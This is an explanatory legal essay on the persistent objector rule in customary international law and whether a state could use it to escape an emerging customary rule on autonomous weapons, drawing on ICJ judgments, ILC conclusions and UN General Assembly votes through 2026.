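# The persistent objector rule and emerging law on autonomous weapons

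## How custom binds states, and where the exemption comes from

Customary international law, or custom, is the unwritten part of international law. It develops from what states do and accept as law, and it normally binds all states, including those that never agreed to it. The persistent objector rule makes an unusual exception for a state that openly and repeatedly opposes a customary rule while it is forming, and that state does not have to obey the customary rule afterwards. This exception could matter for autonomous weapons if most states came to treat some of them as unlawful. The question would then be whether a state that had objected from the start could lawfully keep using them.

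An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is essentially the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. Sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and the weapon strikes when the reading fits a stored target profile. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. Mines meet the definition, and so do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. A drone that steers itself to a target someone has already chosen does not meet it, nor does software that only helps a commander decide.

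The definition is broad enough to include weapons that armed forces have long used, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, so a customary ban on everything it includes is hard to imagine. Any new rule would have to cover a narrower class, such as weapons that target people.

### Practice and acceptance as law

A rule of custom requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission (ILC), the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, restated this test in its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom. Practice covers what states say and do, including military operations, legislation, diplomatic notes, conduct around resolutions and sometimes inaction. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. Opinio juris is the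 sense that the law requires or permits the conduct, and it distinguishes custom from habit. The ILC calls a legal conviction with no practice behind it "mere aspiration".

One of the Commission's illustrations comes from 1996, when the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered whether custom specifically prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. The court found an emerging belief that their use was illegal, but also a strong attachment to deterrence, and the tension between the two stood in the way of a ban. Prohibitions are hard to prove in any case, because the practice that supports them consists largely of states not doing something. A state's restraint counts towards a ban on a weapon only if the state refrains because it thinks the law requires it to, and not because the weapon is expensive or useless.

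A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a government that dislikes a treaty on autonomous weapons can decline to sign. A state must do more to stay out of a customary rule, and its silence may even count as acceptance if it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice described customary rules as having "equal force for all members of the international community" and said that no state could exclude itself at will. The persistent objector rule is an exception to that principle, though its basis in early court decisions is weaker than its fame suggests.

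### Two judgments

The case usually cited for the exemption is a dispute over fishing grounds. Norway's coast north of the Arctic Circle has fjords and a fringe of islands, rocks and reefs. Under a 1935 royal decree, Norway measured its four-mile belt of territorial waters from straight lines between points on the outer edge of this fringe. Britain, whose fishing boats Norway had been arresting, challenged the lines, arguing in part that a line closing the mouth of a bay could not exceed ten miles.

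The International Court of Justice (1951) disagreed, holding that the ten-mile limit had not become general law. Some states had adopted it in their laws and treaties, and a few arbitral tribunals had applied it between those states, but other states used a different limit. This was enough to decide the point, but the Court added that the limit seemed in any case not to apply to Norway, which had "always opposed any attempt" to impose it on the Norwegian coast. In the French text, the Court used the word *inopposable*, meaning that nobody could rely on the rule against Norway. Lawyers writing in English still say that a rule is "not opposable" to a persistent objector.

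The International Court of Justice's reasoning in the *Asylum Case*, decided the year before, has the same structure. After a military rebellion in Peru in October 1948, the Peruvian authorities sought Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, who took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia classified him as a political refugee and claimed that its classification bound Peru. The treaties it cited did not give it that power, so it also invoked a custom peculiar to Latin American states. The Court found the practice too contradictory, and too influenced by political expediency, to prove such a custom. It added that even if the custom existed among some states of the region, Colombia could not invoke it against Peru, which had "repudiated it by refraining from ratifying" the conventions of 1933 and 1939, the first to contain the rule.

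Both passages come after the Court had found that there was no rule to object to. Neither result depended on them, which is why critics treat them as *obiter dicta*, or side remarks. Norway's counsel had also told the Court that his government invoked history to justify how it applied the general law, and was not claiming exceptional rights.

*Asylum* has a further weakness. In a 2015 report to the United Nations, Michael Wood, who led the ILC's work on custom, cites Maurizio Ragazzi's objection that a regional custom binds only states that have accepted it. On that view, Peru needed no exemption, and the question of persistent objection could not properly arise. Peru's supposed objection was also weak, because it had declined to ratify two treaties, which is much less than openly rejecting a rule. Other scholars, including Maurice Mendelson and Michael Akehurst, have defended the two passages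 as support for the doctrine.

If the critics are right, no decision of the Court rests on the exemption, so its authority has to come from what states and other courts have done since. This matters less than it would in a system of binding precedent, because the Court's judgments bind only the parties and are otherwise a subsidiary means of determining what custom is. Some of the later cases, however, also discuss the exemption only in asides. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court mentioned the Norwegian precedent in 1977 but decided the case on the ground that no general rule existed. In 2011 a judge of Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal was willing to accept that China had persistently objected to limits on state immunity, but did not need to decide the point. Still, judges keep stating the rule, and the International Law Association, a body of scholars and practitioners, found no decision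 that challenges it.

### Conclusion 15

The most authoritative modern wording is Conclusion 15 of the International Law Commission's 2018 set. It has three paragraphs:

1. If a state objected to a customary rule while the rule was still forming, the rule is "not opposable to the State concerned" for as long as the objection lasts.
2. The state must express its objection clearly and communicate it to other states, and the objection must be "maintained persistently".
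3. None of this prejudices "any question concerning peremptory norms", also called *jus cogens*, the small class of rules from which no state may depart.

The Commission's 2016 draft stopped after the second paragraph and left peremptory norms to the commentary. Governments then sent comments, which the United Nations compiled in 2018. New Zealand argued that a state cannot be a persistent objector to a peremptory norm and that the text was incomplete without saying so. El Salvador also wanted the point made clear. Singapore thought it was too early to take a position because the Commission was studying peremptory norms as a separate topic. The Commission then added a paragraph that does less than New Zealand wanted, since its "without prejudice" wording leaves open whether an objection can ever succeed against such a norm.

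The Commission offered its conclusions as practical guidance for courts and others who have to identify custom, and it recommended that the UN General Assembly "take note" of them and circulate them widely. Conclusion 15 does not itself bind any state. Its weight depends on how accurately it describes existing law and on how states receive it, the tests the Commission itself proposes for the work of expert bodies. A government relying on the exemption would cite Conclusion 15 early, but an opponent could argue that the Commission had misread state practice.

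### Whether states use the rule

Scholars disagree about how much states have used the persistent objector rule. Anthony D'Amato wrote in 2014 that states had never invoked it. Mendelson had claimed in 1998 that there was "quite a wealth of state practice" behind it and that the doubters had not looked hard enough. James Green's *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission* draws on a six-year study of the practice and finds more than enough use to show that the rule exists, with more in this century than before, but not very much overall.

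D'Amato's claim is too strong. At the UN conference on the law of the sea in 1982, Turkey described itself as a persistent objector to the twelve-mile territorial sea and said that other states could not assert that limit against it. In 2005, in litigation over Agent Orange, the herbicide US forces had sprayed in Vietnam, the US government argued that it had persistently objected to any customary ban on such chemicals. The US Department of Defense states the exemption as law in its *Law of War Manual*.

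Patrick Dumberry surveyed state practice on persistent objection in 2010 and found no clear case in which an objector had escaped a customary rule once that rule was well established. Counting invocations does not refute this finding, because an invocation can fail. It is relevant to what states believe the law to be, and on that question the evidence for the rule is better. Switzerland told the ILC that its authorities had recognised the concept on several occasions but had never used it. Singapore called the principle existing law, the Nordic countries welcomed its inclusion, and New Zealand generally supported it.

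South Korea was more guarded. In the United Nations compilation, it called the doctrine one of the most controversial in the theory of custom, with substantial consequences for how international law is made, and asked for further review "with great caution". South Korea did not deny that the rule exists, but its comments show that reservations about the rule are not limited to scholars.

According to Green, a substantial minority of the Commission's members were also sceptical that the rule existed, or thought the practice too thin to justify including it. Some argued that it did not belong in a project on identifying custom, since it concerns whom a rule binds, not whether the rule exists. The majority kept it largely because judges might well meet the question and would want guidance. The dispute affected the drafting. The heading of Conclusion 15 is "Persistent objector", without the word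 "rule", because some members preferred "doctrine", "concept" or even "theory". The 2016 commentary described states and courts as invoking the rule "quite frequently", which Green thought slightly overstated. The final version changed this to "not infrequently".

On this evidence, the exemption probably exists. Governments mostly treat it as law, and very few have questioned it in public. But it rests more on general acceptance than on examples of objectors successfully relying on it, so a state that uses it to defend a weapons programme has few precedents to cite.

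### Consent and the generality of law

An older argument about why international law binds states underlies the one over evidence. On the voluntarist view, states are bound only by what they have consented to. Treaties fit this view easily, but custom fits only if silence counts as consent, and then an express refusal should count too. Vaughan Lowe, whom Wood's report for the United Nations quotes, puts the voluntarist case by analogy, reasoning that since no one thinks a group of states can bind an outsider by signing a treaty among themselves, they should not be able to bind it through their practice when it has objected all along.

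The opposing view starts from the idea that general law applies to all states. If each state could choose its customary obligations, the law would differ from one pair of states to the next, and the states with the strongest reasons to break a rule would be the first to opt out. Akehurst thought that new rules would hardly ever emerge if one dissenter could block them. But he also thought that letting the majority bind dissenters would turn custom into a system of voting, with no agreement on how large the majority must be or whether some votes should weigh more than others. The persistent objector rule avoids both problems by letting the new rule take effect while exempting the dissenter.

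The persistent objector rule is an untidy compromise that consent only partly explains. States that say nothing are bound, and a state that changes its mind after a customary rule has formed cannot leave. If refusal of consent were the whole basis of the exemption, one clear objection should be enough. The Netherlands argued to the Commission that a state which had objected properly while a rule was forming should not have to keep repeating its objection. The Commission nevertheless required objectors to persist. Green defends the requirement on practical grounds, arguing that it tests whether an objector is serious and gives other states certainty.

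Commentators also disagree about whom the exemption helps. Mendelson sees it as protecting custom from becoming "the sole preserve of the mighty". Critics reply that objecting persistently over many years takes diplomats, lawyers and attention that most weaker states lack. The critics' point has some force for weapons, since the states best placed to build an advanced system are also well placed to keep objecting to a ban on it.

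Lepard, in *Customary International Law* (2010), accepts the exemption despite the "paucity of practice", because respect for a state's freedom of action will often outweigh the community's interest in binding it, though he does not think it always will. Belarus, which pressed the Commission to give special attention to state consent, also favoured a limited exemption. It would let an objector stay exempt unless most other states contested this for reasons important to the international community. That condition would let the majority veto an exemption meant to protect states from the majority, and the Commission did not adopt it.

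## What a state must do to gain and keep the exemption

A customary rule is presumed to bind every state. In its 2018 commentary on Conclusion 15, the International Law Commission requires a state that claims the exemption to prove that it qualifies, and calls the requirements "stringent". Green sorts them into five conditions: the state must object openly, persistently and consistently, must start before the rule crystallises (becomes binding law), and must keep objecting afterwards.

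### Open objection

A state is responsible for making sure its objection reaches other states, so doubts that its officials voice only to each other do not count. The objection must also show unambiguously that the state rejects the emerging rule or does not intend to follow it. Green explains that both requirements exist because other states need to know where they stand and be able to rely on what the objector has told them.

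The Commission prescribes no particular form for an objection. A speech or a diplomatic note is enough, and a reservation, in which a state joining a treaty excludes one of its provisions, may be too. Declining to join a treaty is a weaker form of objection. Michael Wood's 2015 report for the United Nations quotes James Crawford's view that a simple failure to ratify does not amount to persistent objection. That is a stricter standard than the International Court of Justice applied to Peru in 1950.

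A government may argue that no such rule should exist, that the rule will not apply to it if it does emerge, or both. The Commission gives the example of states that opposed the twelve-mile territorial sea. They may have hoped to keep a narrower limit as the general rule, but they were not prepared to have wider seas enforced against them. So a state that has spent years trying to defeat a rule does not forfeit the exemption by failing to ask for it. The Commission also does not examine motives. Some writers would accept only objections of principle, but Ted Stein, whom Wood also cites, would allow objections based on expediency too.

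A state can maintain its objection through statements alone, without exercising the right it claims. Britain persistently objected to the ban on belligerent reprisals against civilians (otherwise unlawful attacks meant to force an enemy back into compliance with the law), and in Green's view a state in that position does not have to carry out reprisals to maintain its objection. Requiring objectors to exercise the right would be perverse, because a state opposing a ban on nuclear weapons would have to use one. Maurice Mendelson adds that such a requirement would disadvantage states without the military means to act.

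Acting against an emerging rule does not by itself count as objecting to it, at least on Green's reading of how states have reacted to such conduct. He cites a Hong Kong immigration case in which the Court of Appeal held that "evidence of objection must be clear". A state that silently keeps using a weapon may believe that no rule is forming, or may not care, and other governments cannot tell which. Conduct can strengthen an objection the state has also put into words. The Commission's commentary could be clearer on this. It accepts a verbal objection "as opposed to physical action", which Green points out could be read to mean that physical acts never count.

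### Persistence

Isolated objections are not enough, and how many a state needs depends on the circumstances. Olufemi Elias, quoted by Wood, suggests requiring more evidence of objection when a practice is more widespread and better known. Under the Commission's test, which concerns what other states would infer, an objector must restate its position when its silence "may reasonably lead to the conclusion" that it has given up its objection. It need not react every time, especially if its position is already well known.

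The 2016 draft commentary illustrated this with a conference that the objecting state attends and at which other states reaffirm the rule. The United States wanted the example removed. It argued, in comments included in the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), that a state would "rarely, if ever" have to object at a particular conference to keep its status. It said that a delegation may stay quiet for political or practical reasons unrelated to its legal views, and that a statement made after the conference should count just as much.

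The final commentary omits the example. The International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3443rd meeting* (2018) does not explain why, since the members adopted that paragraph without recorded debate. The United States did not win the whole argument, however, because the commentary keeps the test that the example illustrated. Under that test, silence at a conference can count against an objector if other states would reasonably read it as giving up the objection.

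Belarus found the requirement burdensome and feared that a fairly short silence could count as tacit agreement. It asked the Commission to consider whether the state had been in a position to react and whether the circumstances called for a reaction. China also wanted the Commission to consider a state's ability to express its opposition. The final text deals with the circumstances but has no separate test of ability. A small foreign ministry that missed a meeting would have to rely on the Commission's general instruction to judge each case pragmatically.

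### Consistency

A state must object consistently as well as persistently. A government that rejected an emerging rule nine times and endorsed it the tenth would be persistent but not consistent. Green would rename the doctrine the "persistent and consistent objector rule", and he regrets that Conclusion 15 includes only the word "persistently". The Commission's drafting committee understood that word to cover both requirements, and the commentary requires repeated objections to be free of "significant contradictions".

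It is hard to decide which contradictions are significant. In the *Fisheries* case, the International Court of Justice attached little importance to a "few uncertainties or contradictions" in Norway's practice. But according to Green, even one explicit statement contrary to the objection appears to defeat a claim to the exemption. He thinks the word "significant" may mislead, because states have sometimes refused to accept lesser contradictions from one another.

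His example of a statement fatal to an objector's claim comes from Turkey's position on anti-personnel landmines, which the political scientist Richard Price has also analysed. Turkey did not join the 1997 treaty banning these mines until 2003. Lawyers still dispute whether custom bans them, so the case is evidence of how strictly observers judge an objector's record, not of a state losing an exemption it had secured. It is still a warning to governments that want to keep a weapon while sounding sympathetic to a ban. They can share the ban's humanitarian aim and still object to it, as long as they do not accept that the law already requires it.

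The American record on herbicides combines words and deeds. US forces sprayed them in Vietnam while the government denied that any law forbade it, and in 1969 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that treated the wartime use of chemicals toxic to plants as already illegal. Green cites the government's 2005 court statement on Agent Orange as an example of how words and deeds can work together.

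The American record is not entirely consistent. In 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. An opponent would also quote the preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997, because it recognises a prohibition on herbicides "as a method of warfare". The government's best answer on the 1975 order is that Ford presented it as national policy, and a state that refrains for policy reasons has not conceded a legal obligation. Green uses the American objections to illustrate that states do not always demand perfect consistency.

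No court has resolved whether the objection succeeded. The American courts dismissed the Agent Orange claims because they found no settled rule against the spraying when it took place, so the outcome did not depend on the exemption.

### Timeliness

A state must begin to object while the rule is still forming. Once the rule exists, a first objection has no effect, and conduct that might earlier have supported an objection becomes a violation. In the Commission's words, "there is no such thing as a subsequent objector rule". A small minority of scholars, including Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati, have argued that states should be able to withdraw from custom later. Most lawyers prefer the stability of a deadline, because without one a state could accept a rule for decades and then drop it when it became inconvenient.

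Custom has no date of signature or entry into force, so nobody announces the deadline for objecting. David Colson, an American lawyer whom Wood quotes, wrote that the line between a trend and a settled rule is never clear "except perhaps in retrospect". Israel asked the Commission to acknowledge that the exact moment of crystallisation is hard to recognise. The final commentary only partly does so, by noting that it can be hard to tell an objection from a breach.

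The objector bears the risk of this uncertainty. Green notes that even a vigilant state may object too late, and the Commission advises states to object "at the earliest possible moment". In a textbook on international law, Alina Kaczorowska recommends that states react even to developments that do not yet affect their interests. But a government that objects before anyone has formulated the rule has to guess at its content. If the eventual rule is narrower or rests on a different idea, other states can argue that the old objection does not cover it. The safest course is to object early and then again, more specifically, as the rule takes shape.

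### Objection after the rule has formed

Under the last of Green's conditions, which writers sometimes overlook, the exemption lasts only as long as the objection does. A state may abandon its objection at any time, "expressly or otherwise" according to the Commission, and the rule then binds it as it does any other state.

Three governments considered this requirement too demanding. Israel argued that one clear, timely objection generally does not need repeating, and that a state should lose its exemption only if it announces a change in its legal view. Silence or inaction can have non-legal causes, and Israel considered it inappropriate to treat a sovereign state's stated objection as cancelled on the basis of how others interpret its behaviour. It proposed that, under Conclusion 15, the exemption should last for as long as the state "retains" its objection rather than "maintains" it.

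The Netherlands, which first objected to the Commission's requirement in 2015, argued from the theory of consent that the exemption should end only if the objector later acted or spoke in support of the new rule. China said that a state which had expressed unequivocal opposition at an appropriate time "need not do so again", and asked for the commentary to make this clearer.

The Commission kept "maintains", and it kept the sentence under which persistence applies both before and after the rule has emerged.

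The Commission and its critics disagree less in practice than their exchange suggests. Both accept that a well-known objector need not answer every resolution or speech. They disagree about a state that objected clearly when the rule was forming and then said nothing for years while others applied it. On the Dutch view that state is still exempt, but on the Commission's view it may not be. The Commission's version gives other governments a way to find out whether a state still maintains an old objection, but it also means that some states will lose their exemption through neglect.

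Green defends the requirement for another reason: it brings exempt states back under the general law where possible. Elias similarly says the exemption gives objectors time, in the short term, to adjust to a new rule or reach an accommodation with the states that support it. Some past cases support this. States that resisted the twelve-mile territorial sea dropped their objections as part of the wider bargain over the law of the sea, and Mauritania gave up its position on female genital mutilation.

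### Peremptory norms

A state can meet all these conditions and still have no exemption if the rule is peremptory, meaning no state may depart from it. The issue arose in the case of Michael Domingues, whom a Nevada court sentenced to death for murders he committed at sixteen. The United States had long resisted an international ban on executing people for crimes they committed before turning eighteen. When it joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it entered a reservation to the clause containing the ban.

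Domingues took his case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which hears complaints against states in the Americas. In *Roach*, in 1987, the Inter-American Commission had stated that a customary rule "does not bind States which protest the norm". In *Domingues*, in 2002, it repeated that persistent objectors are exempt, but held that the United States was not one because American federal law set eighteen as the minimum age for the death penalty and the United States had accepted the same limit in the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wartime. It also held that the ban had become peremptory, so objecting could not have exempted the United States.

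The finding on consistency is harsh, because the 1992 reservation was a pointed, public refusal, and a federal government can set a higher age for its own courts without conceding that international law requires it. But the reasoning shows that an opponent will look for contradictions in the objector's domestic legislation and in treaties it signed for other purposes. The Inter-American Commission makes recommendations, and the practice continued until the US Supreme Court ended it in 2005 on constitutional grounds.

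Conclusion 15 leaves the effect of peremptory norms open, but the International Law Commission was already addressing it in a separate project. Under a proposal before the International Law Commission (2018), the persistent objector rule is "not applicable" to these norms because they "bind all subjects of international law". The Commission later adopted its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022), in which Conclusion 14 provides that the rule does not apply to such norms.

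In *Statement of the United States of America* (2018), Jennifer Newstead, then Legal Adviser to the US State Department, criticized the project's method in general. She complained that the drafts were "not grounded in legal authority" and worked by deduction from hypothetical cases. When governments debated the finished text at the United Nations in 2022, Cyprus agreed that the exemption should not apply to peremptory norms, because they rank above other rules. A norm becomes peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as one, and Britain argued that objections made while a rule is forming are relevant to whether that has happened.

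Both positions can be right, because objections may help to keep a norm from becoming peremptory but give no protection once it is peremptory. The 2022 conclusions also limit what a lone objector can achieve before then, since they require acceptance by "a very large and representative majority of States" rather than all States.

This matters for weapons because the annex to the 2022 conclusions includes "the basic rules of international humanitarian law", the law governing the conduct of armed conflict. The annex is a non-exhaustive list of norms that the International Law Commission had previously described as peremptory, and it does not specify what those basic rules are. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians is an obvious candidate, and a state could not escape it by objecting, whatever weapon it used.

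A new rule on autonomous weapons would not become peremptory just because it belongs to the same body of law as rules that are. Its supporters would need evidence that states accept that particular rule as allowing no exceptions. In their 2018 comments, the Nordic countries suggested a middle course, urging attention to the kind of rule at issue and to universal respect for fundamental rules, "particularly those for the protection of individuals". The Commission did not add this as a condition, so an objection to a non-peremptory humanitarian rule has to meet the same tests as an objection to a rule on fishing limits.

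## Whether a customary rule on autonomous weapons is forming

A state needs the persistent objector exemption only if there is a rule to object to. No general treaty on autonomous weapons exists. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's November 2026 conference left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Custom could in principle fill the gap. Governments, the ICRC and campaigners have proposed several rules, some much newer than others, and whether custom is filling the gap depends on which rule is considered.

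### Candidate rules

The least controversial candidate for a customary rule would restate existing law. In Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly reaffirms that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to take precautions, and to call off attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. It also bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, Perrin (2025) reports widespread agreement that these rules apply to autonomous weapons.

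A state cannot opt out of these rules. They became custom long before anyone debated autonomous weapons, so a first objection now would come too late. The most basic of them may also be peremptory. If the emerging law on autonomous weapons only restates them, the persistent objector rule is irrelevant to it.

States can still disagree about what the existing rules require. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and lawyers dispute when the user of an autonomous weapon has to do this. The ICRC says commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon ends up selecting, so the user cannot fully meet it when switching the weapon on. A government that reads the duty more loosely than the ICRC does is interpreting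 a rule it accepts. It would need an exemption only if its reading were wrong, and objecting would not give it one.

A ban on weapons whose effects people cannot understand, predict or control would be partly new. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit these weapons, but it also thinks that some are probably illegal already. Its example is a weapon whose machine learning changes how it functions after activation. If users cannot limit its effects, it may count as indiscriminate by nature. The requirement that people understand the system would be new. A weapon might hit the right targets in every test even though no engineer could explain how it recognised them. Under existing law, its legality would depend mainly on its effects, so a state could accept the law on indiscriminate weapons and still object to a separate requirement that weapons be explainable.

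A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be much newer. IHL allows attacks on enemy fighters unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and it has no general exception for attacks triggered by a sensor. The ICRC argues that a person's status can change too quickly for a stored target profile to capture. This is a good reason for a ban, but it does not show that one already exists. The closest precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but whether its ban is customary law remains disputed, and several countries were preparing to leave the treaty in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

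The last candidate is a duty to keep weapons under human control, and it is the hardest to classify. In the ICRC's view, the existing rules on attacks already presuppose human judgement, and people cannot hand their legal decisions to a machine. On that view, the duty is old, so no state can escape it by objecting. Sari treats the ban on delegating legal assessments as a claim that needs examining, and a government that rejected the ban could argue that a duty of human control would be new.

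The content of the duty is also unsettled. Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. The US Defense Department and the ICRC define autonomous weapons by their ability to "select and engage" targets, while the text that the chair of the Geneva expert group circulated in June 2026 uses "identify, select, and engage". A state could argue that a weapon falls outside the longer definition if a person identified the target. A customary rule can be somewhat vague, but it is hard to show that states accept a duty as law while they disagree about which weapons it covers.

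Supporters of limits therefore have reason to describe them as following from old law, since no state could then be exempt, and opponents have reason to describe them as new. But supporters are also asking for a treaty, and opponents can cite that request as an admission that the law does not yet contain the limits supporters want. The ICRC answers that a treaty would both clarify existing obligations and add new ones.

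### The Martens Clause

The most ambitious argument that the law already forbids some autonomous weapons relies on the Martens Clause. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, and several later treaties repeat it. Under the 1977 version, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people when no treaty does. As Perrin puts the argument, leaving life-and-death decisions in war to machines may violate these principles. If so, an objecting state would again be too late, since the clause is more than a century old.

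Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can prohibit anything by itself. They debated this at length in 1995 and 1996, when the International Court of Justice was preparing its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Britain argued that the clause did not establish that a weapon was illegal, and that under its wording one still had to find a customary rule. Russia went further and argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant.

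The Court disagreed with Russia, saying that the clause's continuing existence was "not to be doubted" and that the clause was an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But it did not derive a ban from the clause, and found by eleven votes to three that neither custom nor treaties contained a comprehensive and universal prohibition of nuclear weapons as such. If the principles of humanity and public conscience did not lead to a complete ban on those weapons, they are unlikely to lead to one on autonomous weapons, since some of these are used only to shoot down missiles at sea.

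An argument limited to weapons that target people is stronger, but it still requires a way to establish what public conscience demands. Opinion polls, parliamentary resolutions and United Nations votes could all serve as evidence, but there is no agreement on how much is enough. The Martens Clause is more useful as a guide to interpretation, because it gives a reason to choose the more protective of two plausible readings of an existing rule.

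### What the General Assembly has voted for

The main evidence for a new rule is a series of General Assembly resolutions passed by very large majorities. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons and report on them. The committee approved it in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and the full Assembly adopted it that December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. India voted against it in committee, according to CADE's civil-society account of the vote, *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

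The 2024 resolution passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Klare explains in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the resolution's practical effect was to arrange informal talks in New York in 2025.

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 on 1 December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, Israel and Burundi, which had not opposed the 2024 text, joined the three earlier opponents. China, Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. India neither opposed the resolution nor abstained this time. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international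 alliance of campaign groups.

These majorities are weaker evidence of a customary rule than their size suggests. Resolution 80/57 has four operative paragraphs, which set out the action the Assembly is taking. In them, the Assembly encourages further exchanges, stresses an urgent need to address concerns about the weapons, and puts the subject on the next session's agenda. In the most substantial paragraph, it calls on the parties to the CCW to work towards completing a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". None of the four paragraphs declares any autonomous weapon unlawful. The preamble stresses the importance of the human role in the use of force, but it does not state that the law requires a person to approve each attack.

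A government that votes for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons accepts that the subject deserves more work, but does not say that it believes itself bound by a ban, as opinio juris requires. It may vote yes in the hope that the talks will produce something weak. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a resolution cannot create custom by itself, though it may be evidence of custom or help it to develop. A call for future negotiations is mostly evidence of what states would like the law to become. Stop Killer Robots has every reason to present the resolutions as strong, yet in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) it describes the 2025 text as "a modest approach" and regrets that the text does not launch negotiations.

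Some states have gone further outside the Assembly. Human Rights Watch counts more than 100 countries that consider a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions necessary and achievable. They include more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries that endorsed a joint communiqué in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023. In September 2025, Brazil told the Geneva expert group on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. The number had passed 70 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026).

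States that want a treaty may start to behave as though its main provisions were law. But a state that is ready to negotiate has not yet accepted an obligation. The group's mandate is to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so even agreed wording need not lead to a binding one.

Another 2025 vote suggests that support falls when the language gets firmer. The UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use artificial intelligence. France and Britain joined the United States, Russia and Israel in voting against the resolution. Nuclear command is a separate subject, and some states may have objected more to the resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons than to its demand for human control. Still, the 164 states that voted for more talks on autonomous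 weapons might not all vote for a ban.

### What armed forces do

Custom also requires practice, and armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without an operator's input during the engagement. More than twenty other states have adopted it, according to Sari. Israel's Harpy searches an area for enemy radars and destroys those it finds. Perrin also lists Russia's Lancet-3, which according to one trade description can find and hit a target autonomously, and Türkiye's Kargu-2. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2 to attack militias autonomously, which its maker disputes.

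States have mostly accepted defensive autonomous weapons without protest. This is evidence against a customary ban on all autonomous weapons, but much weaker evidence on whether custom bans those that target people. The ICRC finds that armed forces use autonomous weapons mostly against military hardware, usually where no civilians are present, and almost always with a person supervising who can intervene.

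This restraint matches much of what the ICRC wants a treaty to require, and a supporter of new rules could cite it as state practice. But it counts towards a customary rule only when it comes from a sense of legal duty, and armed forces have other reasons for it. A gun that shoots at missiles is easier to build than one that recognises soldiers, and commanders do not want weapons that might hit their own side.

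Limits on the use of autonomous weapons may also be loosening. The ICRC warns of weaker constraints on where armed forces use these weapons and what they attack. Thalif Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Inter Press Service, 2026) describes their growing use, particularly of drones, in conflicts including those in Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran. Many military drones attack only what a person has chosen, so such reports cannot show how often a machine selected the target. But *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

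Using an autonomous weapon does not automatically defeat an emerging rule against it. If other governments condemned the use as illegal, and the state responsible denied or excused it without claiming a right to it, the episode could even strengthen the rule. Most reactions to autonomous weapons have not been condemnations of this kind. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC renewed their call for binding rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. They were giving a moral warning and asking for new law, and neither speaks for a state, so their statements can influence state practice but do not count as state practice themselves.

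The ICRC points out that states have sometimes banned weapons before armies used them widely, as they did with blinding lasers, but they did so by treaty. Custom is poorly suited to early bans because, when few states have a weapon, the fact that most states don't use it is weak evidence of a customary rule.

On the evidence up to late 2026, no new customary rule on autonomous weapons has formed. A duty of human control and a ban on uncontrollable systems are the most likely to become customary rules, because existing law already supports part of each. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has many advocates, but few governments have said that custom already forbids such weapons.

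### Blocking a rule or escaping it

Opponents can also stop a rule from forming, which is different from being exempt from it. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on Conclusion 15, a rule may still form and bind all other states if only one or a few object, but it does not form if "a substantial number of States" object, because there is then no general practice accepted as law.

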